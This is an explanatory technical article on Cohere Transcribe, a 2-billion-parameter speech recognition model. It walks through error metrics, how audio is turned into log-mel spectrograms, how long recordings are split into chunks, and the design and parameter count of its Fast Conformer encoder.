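# Cohere Transcribe: How the Speech Recognition Model Is Built and Trained

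## What Transcribe is and the terms needed to follow it

Cohere Transcribe is a speech recognition model, which turns recorded speech into a written transcript. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to businesses, released it on 26 March 2026 as cohere-transcribe-03-2026, its first audio model. The model has 2 billion parameters (the numbers that a neural network learns in training) and covers 14 languages. Cohere (2026) reported that on release day the model led the English ranking of the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, a public comparison of speech recognisers that the company Hugging Face hosts. Cohere announced a successor, Transcribe 2, on 7 December 2026, so figures for the March model no longer show the best the company can do.

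Cohere published the model's weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including for profit. The files are in Hugging Face's large public repository of models, but users must request access on the model's page and wait for the authors' approval, according to Microsoft's *coherelabs-cohere-transcribe-03-2026* (2026). Cohere calls the model open source, but "open-weight" is probably the safer term because the company describes part of its data preparation as proprietary. People can also use the model without running it themselves, either by sending files of up to 25 MB to Cohere's online service, which is free within rate limits, or by renting a dedicated instance.

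### Measuring errors and speed

The standard score for a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the model's output with a correct transcript and finds the smallest number of word edits that separates them. An edit can be a substitution (a wrong word), a deletion (a spoken word missing from the output) or an insertion (a word in the output that nobody spoke). With S, D and I for the counts of each, and N for the number of words in the correct transcript,

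$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a station announcer says "the last train to Leeds leaves from platform two tonight" and the recogniser returns "the train to leads leaves from the platform two tonight". The two line up like this:

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | the | last | train | to | Leeds | leaves | from | – | platform | two | tonight |
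| Output | the | – | train | to | leads | leaves | from | the | platform | two | tonight |
| Edit | | D | | | S | | | I | | | |

Three edits for ten spoken words give a WER of 30%. Because N counts only the words in the correct transcript, insertions can raise the WER above 100%. If the recording is "yes" and the output is "yes it is", the WER is 200%. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example from a corpus of telephone calls, where a recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion in a 13-word utterance, for a WER of 76.9%.

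WER counts every word equally. In the example, losing "last" could strand a passenger, while the extra "the" is harmless, yet each error adds ten points. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would generally like a measure that gives "Tuesday" more weight than "of", but have struggled to agree on one that works for every application. The score also depends on how the text is cleaned up before scoring. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leaderboard's scoring code removes punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um", and standardises spellings and numbers, before counting errors, so a low WER there doesn't show that a model punctuates correctly.

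The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. Written Chinese and Japanese put no spaces between words, so a word count depends on where the scorer draws the boundaries. Counting characters avoids this problem. Cohere reports CER for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and WER for the other eleven languages. Suppose the correct transcript is 今天天气很好 ("the weather is lovely today") and the output replaces 气 with 汽, which sounds the same. One of the six characters is wrong, so the CER is 1/6, or 16.7%.

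Speed has its own measure, RTFx, the inverse of the real-time factor:

$$\text{RTFx} = \frac{\text{duration of the audio}}{\text{time taken to transcribe it}}$$

A system that transcribes an hour of audio in two minutes has an RTFx of 30 and a real-time factor (RTF) of 1/30, or about 0.033. RTFx depends heavily on hardware and batching. Srivastav and colleagues ran the open models on one type of NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, with up to 64 clips processed at once. The RTFx of 525 they list for Transcribe on short English clips therefore measures throughput. A single 30-second clip may take longer than 30/525, or 0.057, seconds, because one clip usually leaves much of the chip idle.

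### Tokens, attention, encoder and decoder

Transcribe produces text as tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. A common word such as "train" is likely to be one token, while a rarer one such as "Leeds" may take two. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary of 16,384, according to Hugging Face's *CohereAsr*, the documentation for the software library that Cohere recommends for offline use. English text averages about 1.3 tokens per word, according to Jurafsky and Martin.

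Inside the network everything is a vector, a list of numbers. One vector may stand for a token, another for a short stretch of sound. Self-attention is the operation through which each vector in a sequence takes in information from the others. From every vector the network computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, by taking dot products, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. The new vector at that position is the average of all the values under those weights. For a whole sequence at once,

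$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. The Leeds announcement shows why this is useful. "Leeds" and "leads" sound the same, so the sound at that moment cannot settle which one the speaker meant, but "train to" just before it can. The price is computation. Every position meets every other, so a sequence twice as long needs four times as many comparisons, and recordings make long sequences.

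A Transformer is a network that stacks layers of self-attention, each followed by a small ordinary network. Speech models use such stacks in two roles.

The encoder turns an audio clip into a sequence of vectors, each describing a short stretch of the audio in the context of everything before and after it. It runs once per clip, processes all positions in parallel, and produces no text.

The decoder produces the text, one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the sound X and the tokens so far, so that the probability of a whole transcript is a product of steps:

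$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, X)$$

The simplest way to generate text is to append the most probable token repeatedly until that token is an end marker. Self-attention in the decoder covers only earlier tokens, because the later ones do not exist yet. The decoder receives information about the audio through cross-attention, which uses the same formula as self-attention but takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output.

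This step-by-step procedure makes the decoder use a lot of compute for its size. A clip with a 150-token transcript needs one pass through the encoder and about 150 through the decoder. Cohere therefore kept the decoder small, putting more than 90% of Transcribe's parameters in the encoder.

### Four families of recogniser

Most current recognisers have some kind of encoder, but they differ in how they turn its vectors into text. This is difficult because a recording contains many more short stretches of sound than its transcript has letters, and the training data normally do not mark which stretch belongs to which letter.

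Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) works without a full decoder. A CTC model outputs one label for each encoder vector, then merges neighbouring repeats. Merging alone would lose double letters. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the run d-i-i-n-n-n-e-r-r becomes "diner" instead of "dinner". CTC therefore adds a blank symbol, which means "no letter here". A blank between two n's keeps them separate during merging, and the blanks are removed afterwards. CTC is very fast because it can output all the labels at once, and it also suits streaming, where text has to appear while the speaker is still talking. However, it chooses each label independently of the others, so the output stage doesn't capture which words tend to follow which, and accuracy suffers.

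Like CTC, a transducer uses the blank and moves through the audio in order, but it adds a second, smaller network, the predictor, whose input is the text so far. A joint network combines the predictor's output with the current encoder vector to compute the next token. This removes CTC's independence assumption and still allows streaming. A recent variant, the token-and-duration transducer (TDT), also predicts how long each token lasts, so it can skip ahead through the audio.

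Transcribe, like OpenAI's Whisper, is an attention encoder-decoder (AED) model, which has a full decoder and cross-attention. An AED model needs no rule for merging labels, because its cross-attention weights determine which part of the audio is relevant to each token. Jurafsky and Martin consider AED models more accurate than CTC models but less suited to streaming, because the encoder must normally process the whole input before the decoder can start.

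LLM-based recognisers attach an audio encoder to a large language model, which serves as the decoder. Srivastav and colleagues point out that this decoder has the same underlying architecture as an AED decoder and also works token by token. Unlike an AED decoder, it has already been trained on large amounts of text, so it can also work as a text model on its own. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and IBM's Granite 4.0 1B Speech. Cohere argues that this approach makes a recogniser cheaper to train but slower and more expensive to run.

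The leaderboard gives some idea of how much the choice of decoder matters, because it includes a model from each family that uses a Fast Conformer encoder, as Transcribe does. In late March 2026, the RTFx figures on short English clips were 2,730 for NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B, 3,390 for its transducer Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, 525 for Transcribe and 418 for NVIDIA's LLM-based Canary Qwen 2.5B. The faster families were generally less accurate, with the best transducer ranking 10th and the best CTC model 34th. These models also differ in size and training data, so the decoder doesn't explain all of the differences in speed and accuracy.

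The same numbers support Cohere's case against LLM-based designs fairly well. Granite 4.0 1B reached 280 and Qwen3-ASR 148, even though both are smaller than Transcribe. Canary Qwen comes much closer, so the penalty depends on how a team builds the model. Transcribe combines a Conformer-type encoder with a Transformer decoder and is trained from scratch. This combination is not exotic, but Srivastav and colleagues counted only six open models that pair those two types of component, compared with 18 that pair a Whisper encoder with a Transformer decoder.

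### From recording to text

A recording starts as a waveform, a list of air pressure measurements. According to Cohere, the preprocessing software converts it to 16,000 measurements per second and averages stereo channels into one. The software then computes a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of sound energy on a logarithmic scale at each time and pitch. The encoder turns that grid into a sequence of vectors. The decoder uses those vectors to produce tokens, which the software joins into text.

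The worked example is a 30-second English clip in which one station announcer reads the evening's departures, including the last train to Leeds. At 16,000 measurements per second, the waveform is a list of 480,000 numbers. The clip stays whole because the library that Hugging Face documents, at its default settings, splits only recordings longer than 30 seconds.

Jurafsky and Martin put the average word in natural conversation at about 250 milliseconds. At that pace, an announcer who never paused would say 120 words in 30 seconds, or about 156 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. A real announcer would say fewer words, but Transcribe may split English words into slightly more tokens than that average because its vocabulary has to cover 14 languages. The model has to turn 480,000 measurements into roughly 150 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 16,384, and most of that shortening happens before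 the decoder produces its first token.

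## From sound wave to log-mel spectrogram

The first part of that shortening is ordinary signal processing, with no learned parameters. The feature extractor, a component of the Hugging Face library, turns the waveform into a log-mel spectrogram before the encoder runs. Cohere based this step on an existing design. OpenVoiceOS, which converted the model to another file format, reports in *Cohere Transcribe 2B* that the extractor matches the standard one from NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for speech models, down to the formula that counts the frames. The extractor's source code (Hugging Face, 2025) sets the order of most of the steps.

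### Preparing the waveform

The software first averages the channels of a stereo recording. This causes no problems for most recordings, but call centres often record the customer on one channel and the agent on the other, and averaging mixes the two voices. A user who wants to keep them apart can transcribe each channel as a separate file.

The next step is to resample the audio to 16,000 measurements (samples) per second. Music files usually have 44,100, and telephone audio often has 8,000. The rate matters because later settings count samples, and 400 samples last 25 milliseconds only at 16,000 per second. If a program passed 8,000-sample telephone audio to the extractor as 16,000-sample audio, the speech would be twice as fast and an octave too high. The processor, which wraps the extractor, raises an error unless the caller states a rate of 16,000 (Hugging Face, 2026). The caller therefore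 has to resample the audio first, and Cohere's basic example does this while loading the file. Audio at this rate can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate, which covers most of what distinguishes one speech sound from another. Resampling telephone audio from 8,000 to 16,000 doesn't restore frequencies above 4,000 Hz.

The extractor then adds dither, which is faint random noise. Its standard deviation is 0.00001 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, or about a third of the smallest step in a 16-bit recording. Dither breaks up stretches where every sample is exactly zero, which could cause trouble later when the extractor takes logarithms and divides by a standard deviation. The extractor seeds the random number generator with the clip's length, so a given clip gets the same noise whatever else is in the batch.

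The last operation on the waveform is pre-emphasis, which subtracts most of the previous sample from each sample:

$$x'[t] = x[t] - 0.97\,x[t-1]$$

A slow wave barely changes from one sample to the next, so the subtraction nearly cancels it, but a fast wave changes enough to remain strong. At 100 Hz the amplitude falls to about 5% of its original value, and at 4,000 Hz it rises to about 139%. The subtraction is meant to offset the tilt of the speech spectrum, according to *Speech Signal Analysis*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides. Vowels and other voiced sounds have most of their energy at low frequencies and would otherwise dwarf the hiss of the "s" in "last". The slides give 0.95 to 0.99 as the usual range for the coefficient, so 0.97 is a conventional choice.

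### From samples to mel bands

Speech changes constantly, but it is close to steady over a few hundredths of a second. The extractor works on frames of 400 samples (25 ms) and starts a new one every 160 samples (10 ms), so neighbouring frames overlap by 15 ms. It multiplies each frame by a Hann window, a smooth curve that rises from zero to one and falls back to zero, because an abrupt edge would spread energy across all frequencies. The overlap makes up for the samples that the window fades out.

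A Fourier transform then breaks each frame into waves of different frequencies. The transform uses 512 points because its fast algorithm works best when the length is a power of two, so the software pads the frame's 400 samples with 112 zeros. The padding adds no real detail. The result is 257 frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz, spaced 31.25 Hz apart. The extractor keeps the power at each frequency and discards the phase, which is the position of each wave in its cycle.

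The next step groups those 257 frequencies into 128 mel bands. The mel scale spaces frequencies roughly as listeners perceive pitch: a step from 200 to 300 Hz sounds much larger than one from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz. The most common formula for converting a frequency f in hertz to mels is

$$m = 2595\,\log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

Transcribe's extractor uses a different version. It builds its bands with librosa, an audio library whose default scale follows a toolbox by Malcolm Slaney and is linear below 1,000 Hz and logarithmic above. With the constants in *hz2mel* by dpwe (2005), a conversion script from Columbia University, the formula is

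$$m = \begin{cases} \dfrac{3f}{200} & \text{if } f < 1000 \\[2ex] 15 + 27\,\dfrac{\ln(f/1000)}{\ln 6.4} & \text{if } f \ge 1000 \end{cases}$$

The two scales use different units (1,000 Hz is about 1,000 mels on one and 15 on the other), but only the spacing matters here. The software spaces the centres of the 128 bands evenly in mels between 0 and 8,000 Hz. Each band is a triangular filter that gives full weight to its centre and less to the frequencies on either side. In hertz, the centres are about 23 Hz apart below 1,000 Hz and about 190 Hz apart near the top, so 42 of the 128 bands cover the lowest eighth of the range. These low centres are closer together than the 31.25 Hz steps of the Fourier transform, so neighbouring bands there carry much of the same information.

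The extractor then takes the natural logarithm of the energy in each band, first adding 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) because the logarithm of zero is undefined. People perceive loudness, like pitch, on a scale closer to logarithmic than linear. A shout can carry thousands of times the power of a murmur, and the logarithm brings both into a similar range.

### Normalisation and the finished grid

In the final step, the extractor computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each band over the whole clip and rescales every value L in that band:

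$$z = \frac{L - \mu}{\sigma + 0.00001}$$

Subtracting each band's mean removes differences unrelated to the words. Doubling the volume of a recording multiplies its power by four, which adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to every value in the grid. The mean of each band rises by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the change. It also cancels most of the effect of a microphone that consistently picks up some frequencies more strongly than others.

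Normalisation also undoes most of the pre-emphasis. Pre-emphasis multiplies each frequency by a nearly constant factor, which the logarithm turns into a constant added to the band. Subtracting the mean then removes that constant. The filter still matters in very quiet passages, where the small number added before the logarithm is not negligible, but it probably has less effect here than in a system without normalisation.

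Normalisation also gives a clip that contains only faint background noise about the same spread of values as a clip full of speech. This may contribute to the model's tendency to produce text from silence.

For the 30-second station announcement, the sizes at each stage are:

| Stage | Size |
|---|---|
| Waveform | 480,000 samples |
| Overlapping frames | 3,001 frames of 400 samples |
| Power spectrum | 3,001 frames × 257 frequencies |
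| Log-mel spectrogram | 3,001 frames × 128 bands |

The frame count is 480,000/160 + 1 = 3,001, because the software centres one frame on the very start of the clip and another on the very end. It then marks the last frame as padding, which leaves 3,000 valid frames. The finished grid holds 384,128 numbers, only a fifth fewer than the waveform. The sequence length shrinks much more, from 480,000 steps to about 3,000, and the encoder then shortens it a further eightfold.

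vLLM, which Cohere recommends for serving the model in production, has its own front-end code. It follows the same steps but rounds the window and mel filters to a 16-bit format and generates the dither differently, so the encoder's input for the same recording can differ very slightly between programs.

### Splitting long recordings

Cohere's example of long audio is a 55-minute earnings call. At four words per second, the pace assumed for the announcer, its transcript could run to about 17,000 tokens. The decoder's limit is 1,024 tokens, or roughly three minutes of continuous speech. Processing the whole call at once would also take a lot of computation, because self-attention's computation grows with the square of the input length. The extractor therefore cuts a long waveform into pieces before it adds the dither, and every later step, including normalisation, treats each piece as a separate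 clip.

Each piece can be at most 35 seconds long, and the extractor looks for a cut between 30 and 35 seconds after the piece starts. It divides this stretch into windows of 1,600 samples (0.1 seconds), computes the average energy of each, and cuts at the start of the quietest one. The next piece begins there, and the procedure repeats until no more than 35 seconds remain. Hugging Face's documentation gives 30 seconds as the threshold for splitting, but in the code, the splitting function returns recordings of 30 to 35 seconds whole.

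The last window that the code checks starts 4.8 seconds into the search, so every piece except the last is between 30 and 34.8 seconds long. The 3,300-second earnings call would therefore be cut into 95 to 110 pieces, or about 102 if the quiet points were spread evenly over the search window. With 102 pieces, self-attention in the encoder needs about a hundredth of the comparisons it would need for the uncut call. The model can also process the pieces in parallel, since none of them depends on another.

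The 35-second length may come from training. A comment in parakeet-rs' *Cohere Transcribe ASR engine*, an independent program for running the model, gives it as the length of the training clips and adds that longer audio "transcribes fine". This is one developer's reading of a configuration file, but it would explain why the library cuts audio so far short of the decoder's limit.

The pieces do not overlap, according to Hugging Face's documentation, which describes the setting for the 5-second search window as "not actual overlap between chunks". Speech Technology's *Cohere Releases Cohere Transcribe*, a trade-press report, instead describes overlapping chunks and a step that reassembles the overlapping text. The confusion is understandable, because the setting is called "overlap_chunk_second" and a comment in Hugging Face's own processor code mentions "overlapping chunks". vLLM's documentation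 also defines a setting of the same name as a real overlap, but *Wrong timestamps if audio > 30s* (2026), a user's bug report, pointed out that this definition was wrong.

The Hugging Face library's code cuts the audio into pieces that don't overlap, with each piece starting at exactly the sample where the previous one ended. The joining step puts the texts in order, drops any empty ones, and joins the rest with a space, or with nothing between them for Chinese and Japanese. It doesn't remove repeated words, so if the pieces did overlap, words near the cuts would appear twice.

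### What the cuts cost

The decoder starts every piece of audio with the same control tokens and no text from the previous piece. The most visible result is false punctuation. In *Can Cohere somehow handle punctuation and capitalization on chunk boundaries?*, a post on the model's discussion page, a user reports that "Best of them come from the UK" became "Best of them. Come from the UK." when the audio was cut after "them". The user tried requiring longer silences before a cut and padding the pieces, but neither helped.

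That user split the audio with a separate voice detector, so the example doesn't show how often Cohere's own splitter causes the problem. But the cause is the same, and a call split into 102 pieces has 101 places where it could happen. Cutting at quiet points should help because speakers often pause between sentences, but they also pause mid-sentence. The leaderboard's word error rates ignore punctuation and capitals, so they don't measure this kind of mistake.

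Cuts can also cause wrong words. Suppose the station announcer talks for two minutes and a cut falls between "the last train to" and "Leeds". The second piece then starts with "Leeds", without the earlier words that distinguish it from "leads". The rest of the sentence may still be enough for the model to get it right, but it has less context. The model may also spell a name inconsistently across a recording, because its spelling of an unusual company name in the first minute has no influence on its spelling in the fortieth.

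The quietest tenth of a second is also not always a pause. If someone talks without a break for the full 5 seconds, or music plays underneath, the splitter still has to cut. The quietest point may then fall inside a word, such as in the brief closure before the second "t" in "ticket", and the cut splits the word between two pieces. An overlap would give the model another chance to transcribe the word, but would make the pieces harder to join. Recordings that fit in a single piece avoid the problem. For longer ones, without an overlap, a user can choose the cuts by hand, at the ends of sentences.

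## The Fast Conformer encoder

The encoder takes as input the log-mel spectrogram of the 30-second announcement, a grid of 3,001 frames by 128 bands. A few convolutions reduce the 3,001 frames to 376 positions of 80 milliseconds each, and a stack of 48 identical blocks then processes the vectors at those positions. Cohere chose an existing design, the Fast Conformer, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2023 as a version of Google's 2020 Conformer that needs less computation.

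### Why speech suits both convolution and attention

A convolution computes each output from a small window of neighbouring inputs, using the same weights at every position. This suits speech because a given sound looks much the same in the spectrogram wherever it occurs. A "t", for example, is a brief silence followed by a burst of noise, whether it comes two seconds into the clip or twenty. The network can learn one detector for it and apply that detector throughout the clip.

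Convolution is limited by its short reach. A Fast Conformer's standard convolution window covers nine positions, so each output draws on 320 milliseconds of context on either side. Each further block adds another 320 milliseconds, so convolution alone would need 12 blocks to connect two sounds just under four seconds apart.

Self-attention connects any two positions in a single step, but it has no built-in preference for neighbours, so it has to learn from data that adjacent sounds usually matter most. Gulati, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Conformer*, argued that a recogniser uses its parameters more efficiently if convolution handles local patterns and attention handles distant ones, and they put both into every block.

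### What the Conformer papers measured

Gulati and colleagues trained their models on LibriSpeech, about 970 hours of audiobook readings with two test sets, "clean" and the harder "other". The largest Conformer, with 118.8 million parameters, reached a WER of 2.1% on "clean" and 4.3% on "other" without a separate language model. An earlier Transformer-based transducer with 139 million parameters had reached 2.4% and 5.6%. The best convolutional network, ContextNet, came much closer to the Conformer, with 2.1% and 4.6% at 112.7 million parameters.

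To find out which parts of the Conformer block mattered, Gulati and colleagues turned it back into an ordinary Transformer block one step at a time, keeping the number of parameters constant. The WER on the harder test set rose from 4.3% to 4.5% when they replaced the activation function, to 4.9% after they removed the convolution, to 5.0% after they merged the two feed-forward modules into one, and to 5.6% after they removed information about relative positions.

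The Conformer paper concluded that convolution was the most important feature, yet the largest single change in this series comes from the last step, which removes relative positions. This may be because the convolution had already been removed by then. A convolution treats the previous position differently from the next one, which gives the network some information about order, so relative positions probably matter more without it.

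Other settings made little difference. Windows of 3 to 65 positions gave WERs between 4.29% and 4.46% on the harder set, with the best result at 32.

The Conformer's main drawback was the amount of computing it needed. It shortened its input only fourfold, to positions of 40 milliseconds, and the shortening stage took more than 20% of the computing time in the 120-million-parameter version. Rekesh, Koluguri and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Conformer with Linearly Scalable Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition*, made four changes in sequence and measured the result after each. They timed the encoder on an A100 graphics processor with batches of 128 clips, each 20 seconds long. In the table, a multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition.

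| Version (changes accumulate) | WER, harder LibriSpeech set | Clips per second | Multiply-adds (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer | 5.19% | 169 | 143.2 |
| Eightfold shortening | 5.11% | 303 | 92.5 |
| Depthwise-separable convolutions in the shortening stage | 5.12% | 344 | 53.2 |
| 256 channels there instead of 512 | 5.09% | 397 | 48.8 |
| Convolution window of 9 in the blocks instead of 31 | 4.99% | 467 | 48.7 |

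The final version was 2.8 times as fast as the original and needed about a third of the arithmetic. The smaller window barely changed the number of multiply-adds but raised the speed by 18%, so the multiply-add count is only a rough guide to running time.

The small improvement in WER is less certain. When Rekesh and colleagues trained on 25,000 hours of speech, the Fast Conformer with a CTC output beat the Conformer on all four test sets, but with a transducer it did better on two and worse on two. Accuracy probably stayed about the same. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the speed-up is only about 2.4 times, and cutting the channels further, to 128, raises it to 2.7 times but starts to reduce quality.

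The experiment closest to Transcribe's design paired the encoder with a six-layer Transformer decoder to translate English speech into German. Replacing the Conformer with a Fast Conformer cut the total time from 267 to 161 seconds, and the translation score (BLEU, where higher is better) rose slightly from 31.0 to 31.4. In another test, where the decoder had to write out a speaker's intent as structured text, the time fell only from 210 to 191 seconds. Rekesh and colleagues explain that the slow, token-by-token decoder took up most of that time. A faster encoder therefore saves the most time when the decoder accounts for little of the total.

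The Fast Conformer researchers also enlarged the design to 1.1 billion parameters by stacking 42 blocks with a width (the length of the vector at each position) of 1,024. This lowered the WER on the harder LibriSpeech set to 2.52%, from 2.88% for a 600-million-parameter version. To keep training stable for the largest model, they first pretrained its encoder on audio without transcripts. Transcribe's encoder is even larger, but Cohere says it trained the model from scratch on transcribed speech.

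According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, NVIDIA has since paired the Fast Conformer with a Transformer decoder in its Canary recognisers, so Cohere was scaling up a combination that already worked.

### Shortening the clip eightfold

The shortening stage treats the spectrogram as a picture with time on one axis and pitch on the other. According to the source code that vLLM publishes for Transcribe, it applies three convolutions, each with a window of 3 frames by 3 bands. Each has a stride of 2, which means that the window moves two steps at a time and so roughly halves the grid in both directions. With one row of padding at each edge, an axis of length L becomes

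$$L' = \left\lfloor \frac{L-1}{2} \right\rfloor + 1$$

The 30-second clip shrinks as follows, assuming the Fast Conformer's standard 256 channels. A channel is the output of one learned filter.

| After | Positions in time | Bands | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel spectrogram | 3,001 | 128 | 1 |
| Convolution 1 | 1,501 | 64 | 256 |
| Convolution 2 | 751 | 32 | 256 |
| Convolution 3 | 376 | 16 | 256 |

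Each position now has 16 × 256 = 4,096 numbers. A linear layer (a multiplication by a matrix of learned weights) converts them into a vector of 1,280 numbers, the width the encoder keeps from here on. The code records that the last of the 3,001 frames was padding, so 375 of the 376 positions contain real audio. At 80 milliseconds each, they cover exactly 30 seconds. The windows of successive convolutions overlap, so each position draws on 15 frames, or 165 milliseconds of sound.

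Convolutions 2 and 3 are depthwise-separable, which reduces the weights and computation they need. An ordinary convolution from 256 channels to 256 channels has a separate 3-by-3 filter for every pair of input and output channels, or 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. A depthwise-separable convolution instead applies one 3-by-3 filter to each channel separately (the depthwise step), then mixes the channels at each point of the grid (the pointwise step). Together the two steps need 9 × 256 + 256 × 256 = 67,840 weights, almost nine times fewer. Convolution 1 is an ordinary convolution, but it has only one input channel, so it needs just 9 × 256 = 2,304 weights.

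Self-attention requires much less computation on the shorter sequence. With 376 positions, there are 376² = 141,376 pairs to compare. Fourfold shortening, as in the original Conformer, would leave 751 positions and 564,001 pairs, about four times as many. Without shortening, there would be about 9 million pairs.

Earlier designs often stopped at fourfold shortening, partly because CTC cannot output more labels than the encoder has positions. Rekesh and colleagues found that with single letters as labels, most LibriSpeech training clips would exceed this limit after eightfold shortening, so they switched to longer pieces of text. Transcribe has no such limit, because its decoder can produce any number of tokens. Even at the announcer's fastest pace, about 156 tokens in 30 seconds, there are 2.4 positions per token.

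The shortening may also explain part of Transcribe's speed advantage over OpenAI's Whisper, whose encoder keeps 1,500 positions for 30 seconds. The model page of *cohere asr ja*, a version of Transcribe fine-tuned for Japanese, cites the heavier shortening to explain how the model can be "bigger but faster" than Whisper large-v3-turbo. The page doesn't measure this effect separately, but having a quarter as many positions should save a lot of computation in an encoder of similar size.

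### Inside one block

Every block takes in 376 vectors of 1,280 numbers and returns 376 vectors of the same size. In vLLM's code, a block with input x computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
a &= x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FFN}_1(\text{LN}(x)) \\
b &= a + \text{MHSA}(\text{LN}(a)) \\
c &= b + \text{Conv}(\text{LN}(b)) \\
y &= \text{LN}\left(c + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FFN}_2(\text{LN}(c))\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

FFN is a feed-forward module, MHSA is multi-head self-attention and Conv is the convolution module. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the 1,280 numbers of each vector to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies a learned scale and shift. Each module adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes deep stacks easier to train because information can pass through many blocks unchanged.

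**Feed-forward modules.** These process each position separately. A linear layer expands the vector from 1,280 to 5,120 numbers, an activation function called Swish transforms each number, and another linear layer shrinks the vector back to 1,280. Swish multiplies a number by a value between 0 and 1 that grows with the number itself:

$$\text{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

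The block has one such feed-forward module at each end, and each contributes at half weight. Gulati and colleagues found that this arrangement helped slightly, giving a WER of 4.3% on the harder LibriSpeech test set, compared with 4.5% for either a single feed-forward module or two at full weight.

**Self-attention with relative positions.** Plain self-attention ignores order. If someone shuffled the 376 vectors, each would still get the same result, because the scores depend only on what the vectors contain. Transcribe adds the distance between positions to the score. For a query at position i and a key at position j,

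$$s_{ij} = \frac{(q_i + u)^{\top} k_j + (q_i + v)^{\top} W_p\, r_{i-j}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The vector r encodes the distance i − j using sines and cosines of many frequencies, W_p is a learned matrix, and u and v are learned vectors shared by every pair of positions. The rest works as in ordinary attention.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The product of q and k measures how well the contents of the two positions match, and the product of u and k lets some sounds draw attention from every position. The product of q and r makes the preferred distance depend on the sound at position i, while the product of v and r adds a general preference for certain distances, such as those between close neighbours. Because position enters the formula only as distance, the relation between "train to" and "Leeds" is the same at 3 seconds as at 23. Gulati and colleagues took this method from a language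 model called Transformer-XL because it works better on clips of different lengths.

The block runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head works on its own slice of the queries, keys and values, so different heads can detect different patterns. With 8 heads, each slice is 1,280/8 = 160 numbers long.

**The convolution module.** This has six steps:

1. A pointwise convolution doubles each vector from 1,280 to 2,560 numbers. It looks at one position at a time, so it is the same as a linear layer.
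2. A gated linear unit splits the result into halves g and h and returns g × σ(h), number by number. The half h works as a set of volume controls for g, and the vector is back to 1,280 numbers.
3. A depthwise convolution runs along the time axis, with a separate filter for each of the 1,280 channels. This is the only step in the module that combines different positions.
4. Batch normalisation rescales each channel, using averages that the model stored during training.
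5. Swish transforms each number.
6. Another pointwise convolution mixes the channels.

Experiments also give some support for placing the convolution after self-attention. On LibriSpeech's harder development set, Gulati and colleagues measured a WER of 4.4% for this order, 4.5% with the convolution before self-attention, and 4.9% with the two in parallel.

Transcribe probably uses a window of 9 in the depthwise convolution and 8 attention heads. vLLM's code reads both numbers from the model's configuration file, and its fallback values of 31 and 4 would apply only if nothing else supplied them. According to OpenVoiceOS, Transcribe's encoder uses a settings class that Hugging Face wrote for NVIDIA's Parakeet models, and Hugging Face's *Parakeet* documentation lists 9 and 8 as that class's defaults. Transcribe may not keep these defaults, since it departs from several others, including the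 width, the number of blocks and the number of mel bands. But Rekesh and colleagues also chose a window of 9, which spans 720 milliseconds at 80 milliseconds per position.

### How 48 blocks add up to 1.89 billion parameters

KevinLi11's *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026 (LLM-ASR)*, a version of the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, gives the encoder 48 layers and a width of 1,280. These two numbers and the fourfold expansion in the feed-forward modules are enough to calculate the encoder's size.

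Nearly all the parameters of a block are in matrices whose sides are multiples of the width d, so d² = 1,638,400 is a convenient unit for counting them. A feed-forward module has two d by 4d matrices, or 8d² parameters. Self-attention has five d by d matrices, for the queries, keys, values, output and distances (W_p). The convolution module has one d by 2d pointwise matrix and one d by d pointwise matrix. The exact totals below also include the few remaining parameters, such as the depthwise filters.

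| Part of the block | Matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two feed-forward modules | 16d² | 26.23 million |
| Self-attention | 5d² | 8.20 million |
| Convolution module | 3d² | 4.93 million |
| Five layer normalisations | – | 0.01 million |
| Whole block | 24d² | 39.37 million |

Two-thirds of each block's parameters are in the feed-forward modules. The depthwise convolution filters, which combine neighbouring positions, have only about 13,000 parameters per block. The 48 blocks together have 48 × 39.37 million = 1.89 billion parameters.

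The size of OpenVoiceOS's encoder file is independent evidence that the encoder has 48 blocks. Together with the shortening stage (5.4 million parameters) and a final linear layer that narrows the vectors from 1,280 to 1,024 numbers for the decoder (1.3 million), 48 blocks give 1.897 billion parameters. At full precision each parameter takes 4 bytes, so the file should be 7.59 GB, which is the size OpenVoiceOS lists. With 47 blocks it would be 7.43 GB, and with 49 it would be 7.74 GB. The file size can't confirm the convolution window, because a window of 31 would add only about 5 MB, or the number of heads, which doesn't affect the size.

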